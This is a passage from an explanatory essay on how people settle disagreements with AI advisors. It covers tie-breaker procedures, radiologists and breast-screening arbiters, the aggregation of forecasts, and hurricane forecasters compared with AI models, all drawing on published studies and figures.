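The difference comes from how each procedure handles disagreement. The AI's answer conflicted with the person's own in about a third of cases (21% of all cases where the AI was right, and 13% where it was wrong). People who received advice adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong.

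The table applies these rates to 100 typical cases, 34 of which produce a disagreement. The last row adds a simple rule for comparison.

| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Tie-breaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| No one: always follow the AI | 21 | 0 | 21.0 |

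The people who received advice caught more of the AI's mistakes, which matters if that is why a person is there. But they also rejected about two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them, so much of their success against wrong advice came from habitually sticking to their own answer.

On these averages, always following the AI would have done as well as the tie-breakers, but that doesn't hold in every dataset. The tie-break procedure narrowed the gap where people with advice did worse than the AI alone, and extended their lead where they did better. Always following the AI is also a sensible rule only if an organisation knows that its AI is more accurate than its staff. The tie-break procedure doesn't require that knowledge, and it leaves a person responsible for the decision.

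The figures for people with advice are partly estimates. In four of the datasets, one group worked with the AI and another worked without it, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people changed their minds by comparing the two groups.

### Discrimination and reluctance

Someone who rejects correct advice may be unable to tell that it is correct, or may be unwilling to change their mind about anything. Berger and colleagues separated these explanations with *signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise.

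Imagine that each piece of opposing advice strikes a person as more or less convincing. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is convincing too. The person switches to the AI's answer only when the advice is convincing enough to pass some threshold. Two rates describe the result. The *hit rate* is how often the person accepts opposing advice that is correct, and the *false alarm rate* is how often they accept opposing advice that is wrong. From these, the model calculates

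*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The first quantity, *d*′, measures discrimination and is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, *c*, measures *response bias* and is positive for people generally reluctant to accept advice and negative for those who accept it readily.

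The people who received advice had an average hit rate of 34% and a false alarm rate of 20%, which give a *d*′ of 0.43 and a *c* of 0.63. At that *d*′, someone comparing a correct piece of advice with an incorrect one would find the correct one more convincing only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. By the same formulas, their *d*′ is 0.48 and their *c* is −0.31. They were therefore hardly better than the people with advice at separating the AI's correct answers from its mistakes, but they were more ready to side with it. Their main advantage was that they had no earlier answer to defend. If the people with advice had kept their weak discrimination but been as ready to side with the AI as the tie-breakers were, they would have been right in about 20.7 of the 34 disagreements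 instead of 17.5.

Berger and colleagues blame both people's difficulty telling when the AI was right and their reluctance to accept its advice, and the balance varied between tasks. With hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so people could have matched or beaten the tie-break procedure just by accepting more advice. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so accepting more advice would not have been enough. They would have needed to become much better at telling when the AI was right. The model correctly predicted which procedure would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons.

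Being good at the task didn't seem to help people use the AI's advice well. The researchers grouped people into high, middle and low performers by solo accuracy and found no systematic differences in how the groups responded to advice. The high performers were still the most accurate with AI help, but they had also been the most accurate without it.

Explanations from the AI didn't reliably help either. In four datasets, some people saw explanations, such as which words or parts of an image had influenced the AI. The tie-break procedure was more accurate than these people in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Explanations also had no consistent effect on discrimination.

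### What makes a good tie-breaker

A tie-breaker who hasn't seen the AI's answer can't use knowledge of where the AI tends to fail or notice a gap in its reasoning. They can only solve the problem themselves, so their accuracy in breaking ties is their solo accuracy on the disputed cases. The procedure therefore relies on domain expertise instead of the ability to tell good AI advice from bad. As Berger and colleagues put it, people need "to be good at solving the decision problem on their own".

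The mathematics shows how much expertise it needs. Suppose the first person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a* and the tie-breaker with probability *t*, and that their errors are independent. Then

total accuracy = *ha* + [*h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*] × *t*

The first term is the share of cases where the person and the AI are both right, and the part in square brackets is the share where they disagree. If the first person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the formula becomes 56% + 38% × *t*. A tie-breaker who is also right 70% of the time brings the total to 82.6%, and one who is right 90% of the time brings it to 90.2%. If the tie-breaker is right less than about 63% of the time, following the AI alone would be more accurate.

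Berger and colleagues found a similar dependence in five of the original studies, in which the same people judged the same cases with and without advice. The table shows the gain or loss, in percentage points, from using the tie-break procedure instead of giving the first person AI advice.

| First person's solo performance | Low-performing tie-breaker | Middle-performing tie-breaker | High-performing tie-breaker |
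|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

With a weak tie-breaker, the procedure did worse than ordinary AI advice, whoever went first. The table probably exaggerates the value of a strong tie-breaker, because the researchers ranked people using the same unaided answers that then broke the ties. Anyone who was lucky on those cases therefore counted as a high performer and also broke ties well.

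Participants had little expertise in judging the hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time, so their tie-breaks were almost random. Other participants, who saw the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy, beat the tie-break procedure by 6 points. They could hardly judge the reviews themselves, but they could understand that the AI was usually right. All three comparisons that the tie-break procedure lost came from this dataset.

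The overall result supports a fixed combining rule as much as it supports domain expertise. When a question has two possible answers, the procedure gives the same result as a majority vote among the two people and the AI. It saves effort by collecting the third vote only when the first two differ, which happened in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

### Solving problems alone and with an AI

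Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people are bad at using AI advice, but not that everyone is equally bad. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) looked for stable differences between people, using data from 667 people who answered reasoning questions alone and with an AI, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Access to GPT-4o raised performance by 29 percentage points, and access to Llama by 23.

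Comparing people's raw scores would be misleading if some had harder questions than others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that test designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = person's ability − question's difficulty

A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. Riedl and Weidmann's version of this model gives each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. Suppose two people each solve half of a set of equally difficult questions alone, but with the same AI one solves 80% and the other 60%. Because they did equally well alone, the model attributes the gap to a difference in collaborative ability.

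*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, which Riedl co-wrote, reports a statistical test of whether the two abilities are distinct. Treating them as distinct improved the model's predictive score by 50.9, about five times the standard error. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on questions the AI could solve.

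Perspective-taking, the skill of working out what someone else knows and thinks, predicted collaborative ability. People who were better at it did better with the AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that these people were better at inferring what information the AI had and lacked, and adapted what they told it accordingly. At a perspective-taking score of zero, the estimated benefit of having an AI was about zero, though with a wide margin of error.

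This is some of the best evidence that working with AI involves an ability that solo accuracy doesn't measure. But a distinct ability can still be related to solo skill, and the people who were best alone also performed best with the AI. The finding about perspective-taking is a correlation, so some other trait could explain it.

The study is also only indirect evidence about arbitration, because each person worked with one AI at a time. They may have done well largely by asking good questions and supplying useful context. Those skills would help an arbiter who can question the advisors, but not a surgeon looking at seven finished answers about an injured pelvis.

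### Does a radiologist's skill predict who benefits?

Many of the people in these experiments were not specialists, and expertise might matter more among professionals. In 2025 MIT disowned a much-cited 2024 study of materials scientists that had credited experts' judgment of AI suggestions, so it can't be relied on here. Medical imaging provides better evidence.

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. For each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart, the radiologists estimated the probability from 0 to 100 that it was present. They saw an AI's predicted probabilities for some cases but not for others. The study measured a radiologist's error as the distance between their estimate and the reference answer, and the benefit of AI as how much this error fell when they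 saw the AI's predictions.

AI help made some of the radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. The change ranged from an increase in error of about 1.3 points to a decrease of about 1.4, while their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, either separately or together. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, but they don't support the idea that a hospital could use CVs to identify who will benefit.

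Solo accuracy didn't reliably predict the benefit either, although a careless analysis would have suggested that it did. A radiologist whose error is usually 10 points might have a bad day when reading cases alone and be off by 13. If the radiologist rereads those cases with AI and returns to 10, the AI will appear to have removed 3 points of error. Across many radiologists, this makes AI seem to help those who did worst alone the most, even if it has no effect.

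Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring solo error on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another (*split sampling*). Each extra point of solo error appeared to add roughly a third of a point of benefit without split sampling, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they used it.

Radiologists who were more accurate alone were generally still more accurate with AI help. Two radiologists can benefit equally from AI and still differ in accuracy. If one's error falls from 8 points to 7.5 and another's from 12 to 11.5, both improve by half a point, but the first is still the better person to make the decision.

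*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, a review that pooled many studies, also found that among doctors using AI, juniors were less accurate than seniors after adjusting for the type of scan. Without that adjustment, the difference wasn't statistically significant. The review also compared doctors across different studies, where some may have had harder cases than others.

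How much radiologists benefit from AI doesn't directly measure how well they can tell when it is wrong. A radiologist who ignored the AI would gain nothing, and an expert may gain little because they make few errors. But other results from Yu and colleagues suggest that the radiologists often couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. The AI reduced their error by 0.7 points on average when its prediction was within 20 points of the reference answer, but increased it by nearly 17 in the rare cases when it was off by more than 80.

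### When an AI and a radiologist disagree about a mammogram

Breast screening is one of the few fields in which arbitration is a routine job. In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), two specialists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, one or more other readers usually arbitrate and make the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall. If an AI replaces the second reader, the arbiters must settle disagreements between a person and an AI.

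Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested this with past mammograms from two London centres. They compared the original pairs of readers with the original first reader plus a Google AI, for the same 45,602 women. Twenty-two specialists, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. The specialists looked at the mammogram and any earlier ones before seeing the first reader's opinion and the areas the AI had marked.

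After arbitration, the two arrangements were about equally accurate. The AI arm caught 49.2% of cancers and the human arm 48.0%. These figures are low because the total includes cancers that doctors found only later, between screenings or at the next one about three years on. Researchers can use these later cancers to check whether the AI noticed something the original readers missed.

The AI had flagged about 28% of the cancers found later, but the arbiters overruled most of these early warnings. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, and doctors found the cancer later in 80 of them. The table combines figures from the study, and the numbers of flagged cancers are calculated from percentages.

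| Women whom the AI flagged | Number flagged | AI overruled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | about 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbiters almost never dismissed a cancer that the original screening had found. The AI might have added most by catching cancers that the screening had missed, but the arbiters overruled it on those about as often as on its false alarms.

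The arbiters were not necessarily careless, because some of these cancers may have been impossible to recognise at the time. Researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 dismissed cases. In 36 of those, the AI had marked only the wrong places, so an arbiter who looked there and saw nothing suspicious had a good reason to reject the warning, even though the woman had cancer. But in another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the tumour.

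Expert knowledge may have contributed to some of the mistakes. The arbiters knew that the AI didn't take earlier mammograms into account. Three-quarters of the women with dismissed cancers had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women in the AI arm whose cases went to arbitration. An unchanged appearance is normally reassuring, so the arbiters may have overruled the AI for a reason that is usually sound.

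The study can't show whether the best readers are also the best arbiters. The specialists had between 3 and 36 years of experience, but they made decisions in pairs that changed from session to session, so it is hard to link those decisions to any one person's skill.

### How often should arbiters believe the AI?

Arbiters dismissed an even larger share of warnings in a live NHS service in Scotland. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, had an AI check the mammograms of 10,889 women alongside the usual two readers, who couldn't see its results while they were deciding. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had decided not to recall. Reviewers looked at these cases again, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. In four of the 11 cases, arbitration had already ended without a recall,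 so the AI's warning led people to reverse a decision they had made after discussion.

The reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the flagged cases. They most often dismissed a warning because nothing had notably changed since the last mammogram, and next most often because the marked area looked benign. It is too early to know how many of the 1,290 women whose warnings were dismissed had cancer, because the three-year follow-up has not finished. But finding the 11 known cancers and any the reviewers missed by recalling every flagged woman would have meant more than 1,300 recalls.

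German radiologists accepted far more of the AI's warnings in a study of 461,818 women, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI showed an alert only when it rated a mammogram highly suspicious and the radiologist had read it as normal. Radiologists saw alerts in 2,233 examinations and accepted the alert in 1,077 (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

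The German radiologists may have accepted a larger share of alerts because they saw fewer of them, even if they were no better at judging advice and no more trusting. In Scotland the AI flagged the human decision for about 12% of women, while in Germany radiologists saw an alert in fewer than 1% of examinations. Rare alerts are more likely to be worth acting on, so a sensible arbiter should accept a larger share of them. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, similarly reports that whether AI raises or lowers recall rates seems to depend on its threshold for flagging cases and on how a centre arbitrates disagreements, rather than on the algorithm.

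The German study also reports the opposite disagreement, in which the AI tagged a mammogram as normal but the case still went to a group of radiologists for discussion. These cases led to 1,905 recalls, of which 20 (about 1%) found cancer, compared with 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert.

### Do readers judge an AI differently from a colleague?

Arbiters might treat an AI's opinion with more suspicion than a person's, whatever its quality. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists reviewed each case after seeing the marks made by a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists. In half of the cases, they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person.

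The second readers corrected the AI's mistakes more readily than a person's. When the first reading was equally right or wrong, their odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Telling them who had made the first reading raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. But the extra scrutiny also led them to dismiss 13 correct cancer warnings from the AI, and it didn't make up for the AI's many false alarms. Final decisions were right 80.8% of the time when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person did.

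The second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about benign masses. A radiologist could recognise the deposits from training alone, which would be domain expertise. But the second readers had also received a one-page summary of the AI's common mistakes before the experiment, so some may have relied on knowing where the AI tends to fail. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the summary to only half of the radiologists and measure how well each of them reads the same mammograms alone.

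## Can a person who picks between forecasts beat the average?

A radiologist arbitrating on a mammogram has no middle option, but someone given forecasts of 60% and 90% for the same event can settle on 75%. To beat that average, a person who studies each case has to add something it doesn't reflect. Forecasters also find out how accurate they were, so if practice can make people good at arbitration, they should be among the most likely to have improved.

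### Scoring forecasts and combining them

The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of a probability. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 75%:

- if the event happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625
- if it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.75)² = 0.5625

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some researchers also add the squared gap for the opposite outcome, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question.

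The simplest way to combine forecasts is to average them. Suppose two advisors put the chance of an event at 60% and 90%, and each forecast is scored by its squared error, so lower is better. If the event happens, the forecasts score 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085. Their average, 75%, scores 0.0625. The improvement of 0.0225 is the square of each forecast's distance from the average (0.15²), and it is the same if the event doesn't happen. Averaging two different forecasts therefore scores better, on average, than picking one at random, and it helps most when the forecasts are far apart.

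The PAR model compared averaging with backing one source throughout, whereas an arbiter may choose a source case by case. The higher forecast is closer to the truth whenever the event happens, and the lower one is closer whenever it doesn't, so an arbiter would need to know the outcome to always pick the closer forecast.

Picking the closer forecast most of the time may not be enough either. Suppose events like this one happen 75% of the time. An arbiter who always backs the 90% forecast picks the closer one in three cases out of four, but has a mean score of 0.21, worse than the average's 0.1875, because the rare misses add so much to the score. An arbiter who picked the closer forecast in 61% of the cases where the event happened, and in 61% of those where it didn't, would narrowly beat the average. Unlike the first arbiter, this one would need some ability to tell the two kinds of case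 apart.

A rule can also give more weight to sources with better track records. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested an AI forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. They used 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price serves as the crowd's probability. The market scored 0.111 and the AI 0.126 (lower is better). The best-fitting mixture gave the market about two-thirds of the weight and the AI one-third, and it scored 0.106. Adding the AI's forecasts helped even though they were less accurate, because the AI made different mistakes from the market.

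Weighting doesn't always help. On another set of market questions, the AI scored 0.075, the market 0.097, and a weighted mixture 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone. An organisation with few past cases could easily end up with weights that mostly reflect luck.

A third method pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%, which forecasters call *extremizing*. Suppose three people each say 70%, but for different reasons. The average is 70%, yet someone who knew all three reasons would probably be more confident than that. One formula works with the logarithm of the odds:

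log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *d* × average of log[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

Here each *p* is one person's forecast, *P* is the combined forecast and *d* sets how far to move the combined forecast away from 50%. If the three people all have the same information, *d* should be 1 and the answer stays at 70%. If they started from even odds and their evidence is completely independent, their odds multiply, which is the same as setting *d* to 3 and gives 93%. Alur and colleagues used √3, a value other researchers had proposed. In this example, it gives 81%.

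They also extremized because language models tend to hedge towards 50%. On questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, the plain average of ten AI forecasts scored 0.1140. The formula improved this to 0.1085, and applying a similar adjustment called Platt scaling to the plain average improved it to 0.1076. Extremizing makes the forecast worse whenever the average is on the wrong side of 50%, so it works only if the original forecasts are reasonably good.

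### Who forecasts well

Subject experts have a poor record at political forecasting. For research published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the chances of events up to five years ahead, such as a nonviolent end to apartheid or a coup against Gorbachev. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even random guessing, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015).

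Tetlock and Mellers then helped run the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made over two years of the tournament. The forecasts covered 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Participants' average Brier score was 0.30, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

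Some people were consistently better than others. The researchers identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the tournament. People who did well on one region or type of question also tended to do well on others.

| What predicted accuracy | Correlation with accuracy |
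|---|---|
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Reasoning ability | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

These effects are modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so reasoning ability and political knowledge each account for about 5% of the differences in accuracy. Both might matter more in a less select group, since the participants all had degrees and scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on one reasoning test. The knowledge tests were also fairly unreliable, which tends to weaken correlations.

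Mellers and colleagues also list time spent on a question and frequency of updating among the key predictors. People who update often may be more willing to change their minds, but they also have more recent news, so the frequency of updating isn't purely a measure of judgment.

Political knowledge could help in specific ways. For example, one question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A forecaster who had read only that most members were in favour might have expected a quick yes, while one who knew how easily such votes can be delayed would have been more cautious. But knowing more about politics helped no more than reasoning well, which counts against the view that expertise is nearly all that matters.

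The training gives the clearest evidence of cause and effect because the researchers randomly assigned people to it. It taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to look for trends and to watch for errors such as wishful thinking. The module took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by about 6% to 11% over the tournament's four years. Some of its advice, to average several estimates and to rely on proven statistical models where they existed, amounted to using a fixed rule.

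The project also moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) concludes that these "superforecasters" are "partly discovered and partly created".

Forecasting and arbitrating between forecasts are different tasks. A forecaster finds evidence and turns it into a probability, while an arbiter starts with several probabilities and has to improve on their average. An excellent forecaster could still put too much weight on whichever forecast resembles their own. Students in Herzog and Hertwig's study had to reconcile two of their own guesses, and they mostly did worse than averaging when they chose one or made a new guess.

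One part of the Good Judgment Project came closer to arbitration. In the first year, some participants worked alone but could see how other people's forecasts were distributed. Others worked in teams that shared news articles and criticised one another's reasoning but had no systematic display of members' forecasts. Teamwork was more effective, and the researchers dropped the other arrangement. This suggests that people gain more from hearing the reasons behind conflicting forecasts than from seeing the numbers, although the teams had also received training in teamwork. The scores measure the accuracy of people's forecasts, not whether anyone beat the average of the forecasts they had seen.

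### Teams of people and teams of bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with professional human forecasters in its FutureEval tournaments. The latest results show how well a rule for combining forecasts performs with nobody overseeing it.

Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into a single team forecast, and does the same for the ten best bots, without anyone on either team deciding whose forecast to believe. According to its description of the spring 2026 tournament, it takes the median for yes-or-no questions. For questions with several options, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 100%. For numerical questions, it averages the forecasters' probability distributions.

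*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals finished ahead of the bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in summer 2026, and professionals took six of the top ten places.

Combining bots helped only when the bots were good. In the spring, the top bot scored 4.51 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. Larger teams did worse because each additional bot was weaker than the last. The pattern was the same in the summer, when all 274 bots together scored 12.08 points below the professionals. Choosing the members therefore mattered a lot, but Metaculus did that with a rule too, ranking the bots by their scores on questions the professionals hadn't answered.

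Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap has narrowed similarly on another test. Once bots are as accurate as the best people, an overseer's own forecast is a weak reason to overrule a team of them. The mixture of AI and market forecasts suggests that the overseer's forecast may still be worth including in the average.

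### An AI that reconciles conflicting forecasts

A language model can also be the arbiter. In Alur and colleagues' system, ten AI agents research a question separately and each produces a forecast. The researchers then compared several ways of turning the ten forecasts into one.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Use one forecast, chosen at random | 0.118 to 0.120 |
| A supervisor picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
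| A supervisor reads all ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average | 0.1140 |
| A supervisor searches for new evidence about the disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Plain average, adjusted by Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

The supervisor that had to pick one forecast did no better than choosing at random. The one that could write its own forecast after reading the others did better, but still worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues read the supervisors' reasoning and found that the models gave too much weight to outliers. An unusual forecast may come with a striking argument, which an arbiter who reads all the arguments can easily mistake for a correct one.

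Only the supervisor that looked for new evidence beat the average. It identified what the ten agents disagreed about, such as how often similar events had happened. It then searched the news for answers, produced an updated forecast and rated its confidence in the change. The system used the new forecast only if that confidence was high, and otherwise kept the plain average.

Meehl thought people should treat a formula in much the same way, overruling it only for something like a broken leg. But the successful supervisor differed from the others in two ways: it could search, and it seldom had to commit to its own answer because it could fall back on the average. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. A supervisor without search that could also fall back on the average might have done better than 0.1168.

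The evidence seems to have mattered. In a separate test on 64 live prediction markets, the system scored 0.1002 with search (lower is better). Without search it scored 0.3609, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. A supervisor that only rereads its ten agents' forecasts can weigh the facts they found, but it can't find facts they all missed.

However, the supervisor improved on the plain average's score by only 0.0015, or about 1.3%. Platt scaling, which adjusts the average using one fixed number and requires no reading, improved it by 0.0064, more than four times as much. An organisation that wants better forecasts from its AI systems should probably try Platt scaling before adding a supervisor.

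These results come from an AI arbiter, and a person might be less swayed by outliers or know something that isn't in the news. Researchers could test this by giving people the same ten forecasts, letting some people search for evidence, and comparing everyone's answers with the average forecast. Hurricane forecasters already do a similar task as part of their job.

### Hurricane forecasters and their models

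The US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position and strength of each storm up to five days ahead. Its forecasters see the output of many models before they decide, and later learn where the storm went.

They can also see *consensus* forecasts, which combine several models mechanically. One, called TVCA in the Atlantic and TVCE in the eastern Pacific, is a plain average. Another, HCCA, weights the models by past performance and corrects for their usual biases.

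*Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares all of them on the same forecasts. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between the storm's predicted and actual positions.

| Track forecast | Atlantic, 2 days | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Pacific, 2 days | Pacific, 3 days | Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
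| Human forecasters | 49 | 81 | 169 | 41 | 53 | 112 |
| Plain average of models | 60 | 99 | 190 | 45 | 65 | 128 |
| Weighted consensus (HCCA) | 53 | 87 | 162 | 43 | 57 | 121 |
| Google DeepMind | 41 | 67 | 173 | 39 | 45 | 87 |
| European model | 65 | 103 | 175 | 54 | 71 | 136 |

Meteorologists define a forecast's *skill* as the percentage by which it reduces the error of some baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

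The center's usual baseline is a simple model that uses only the storm's recent movement and the behavior of past storms. A consensus of models is a stricter test of the forecasters themselves. For the Atlantic at three days, their skill is about 18% against the plain average, 7% against the weighted consensus, and −22% against DeepMind's model.

The forecasters therefore beat the plain average comfortably in 2025, the first season in which they used AI models in real time. They may have beaten the older models' average partly by giving more weight to DeepMind's forecasts, which were often available when they made their own. Recognising a good new advisor is a contribution, although a rule that updated its weights quickly might have done it too.

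Over the longer period from 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were only about as accurate as the best consensus forecasts, including the plain average. The 2025 figures also come from only 13 storms, and a forecast made at noon tends to share its errors with the one made at 6 a.m., so a lead of a few percent could be luck.

In most of these comparisons, the forecasters would have predicted storm tracks more accurately by copying DeepMind. Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's advantage in the Atlantic as slight, but its errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the forecasters' from one to three days ahead. By 6 September 2026, DeepMind was still ahead, beating the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

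At the start of the 2025 season, though, nobody could have justified copying the forecasts of DeepMind's model, because it had no record in live forecasting and the center had to protect people from storms while learning how good the model was. By late 2026, the center had less excuse for departing from them. When it kept its track for Hurricane Isaias west of DeepMind's, the compromise made the forecast less accurate, as it often had over the previous two seasons.

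The forecasters did well on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025, even though the models disagreed widely. Weak winds were steering the storm, and it was unclear how quickly it would develop. Four days before landfall, the center predicted that a major hurricane would cross western Jamaica, and was off by only 11 nautical miles. According to NOAA, the US agency that runs the center, the official forecasts for Melissa outperformed nearly all the models. DeepMind's model did about as well or slightly better.

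### Where the forecasters add value

Human forecasters have done better against models and consensus forecasts when predicting a storm's strength than when predicting its path. In the Atlantic in 2025, official forecasts of maximum wind speed three days ahead were off by an average of 14.6 knots. DeepMind's error was the same, and the consensus forecasts were off by 15.9 to 17.7 knots. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters beat DeepMind at every interval and were about level with the best consensus forecasts.

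Their clearest advantage is in *rapid intensification*, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within a day. To judge these forecasts, Cangialosi and colleagues used a score that ignores the many occasions when everyone correctly expected nothing unusual:

critical success index = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

For storms that intensified rapidly between 2023 and 2025, the forecasters had a higher index than the models in both oceans, and they caught more of the events. Their errors were also smaller than the models' at nearly every interval in the Atlantic, but in the Pacific some models did better beyond 36 hours.

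Averaging may be part of the reason. If two models predict that a storm will strengthen by 40 knots and three predict almost no change, the average is about 16 knots, which none of the five predicts. A forecaster who sees signs of rapid intensification can side with the two. Compromise is least attractive in a split like this, and choosing a side takes knowledge of meteorology as well as familiarity with the models.

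Forecasters also know which models to ignore for which purpose. In 2025, the European center's AI model was very good at predicting tracks, but so bad at predicting strength that a simple forecast based on past storms would have been better. Its developers have since introduced a correction for one version. Once someone has identified a model's weaknesses, a rule can take them into account. HCCA already corrects for known biases, and Local 10 reports that it was the most accurate at predicting storm strength in the first part of the 2026 season.

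Measuring errors alone also misses forecasters' effort to keep the forecast steady from one update to the next. A model's predicted track can swing back and forth every six or 12 hours, and a county can't order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon. Forecasters therefore wait to see whether a shift is a real trend before they follow it fully. Between 2023 and 2025, official track forecasts changed less between updates than those of the plain average, HCCA and three leading individual models.

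Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost Hawaiian islands in September 2026, shows the trade-off between accuracy and steadiness. DeepMind's track errors were substantially smaller than the center's over the life of the storm, but its predictions for the approach to Hawaii jumped around before settling on a shift to the east. The official forecast moved east gradually, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought it found the right track near Hawaii sooner than DeepMind's did. The center gives up some accuracy for this steadiness because people have to act on each forecast before the next one arrives.

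## What agreement and disagreement reveal when advisors share errors

The hurricane center's two consensus forecasts settle disagreements between models in ways common in machine learning. The plain average, like a majority vote, counts every model equally. HCCA weights the models by past performance, which resembles *stacking*. In stacking, engineers use past cases to learn how best to combine the models' answers, and in the simplest version each model gets one fixed weight. In a third method, *gating*, the choice of which model to trust depends on the case itself. If that choice comes first and only the chosen model answers, engineers call the method *routing*.

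Human arbiters have similar options. A hospital could set fixed weights for its AI systems based on their track records, without needing anyone who can read a scan. A gate has to identify the type of case but doesn't have to solve it. The chess arbiter that learned from results was a gate, since it chose between Maia and Leela from the position alone. A person who knows that one system is less accurate on scans from older machines can choose between systems in the same way.

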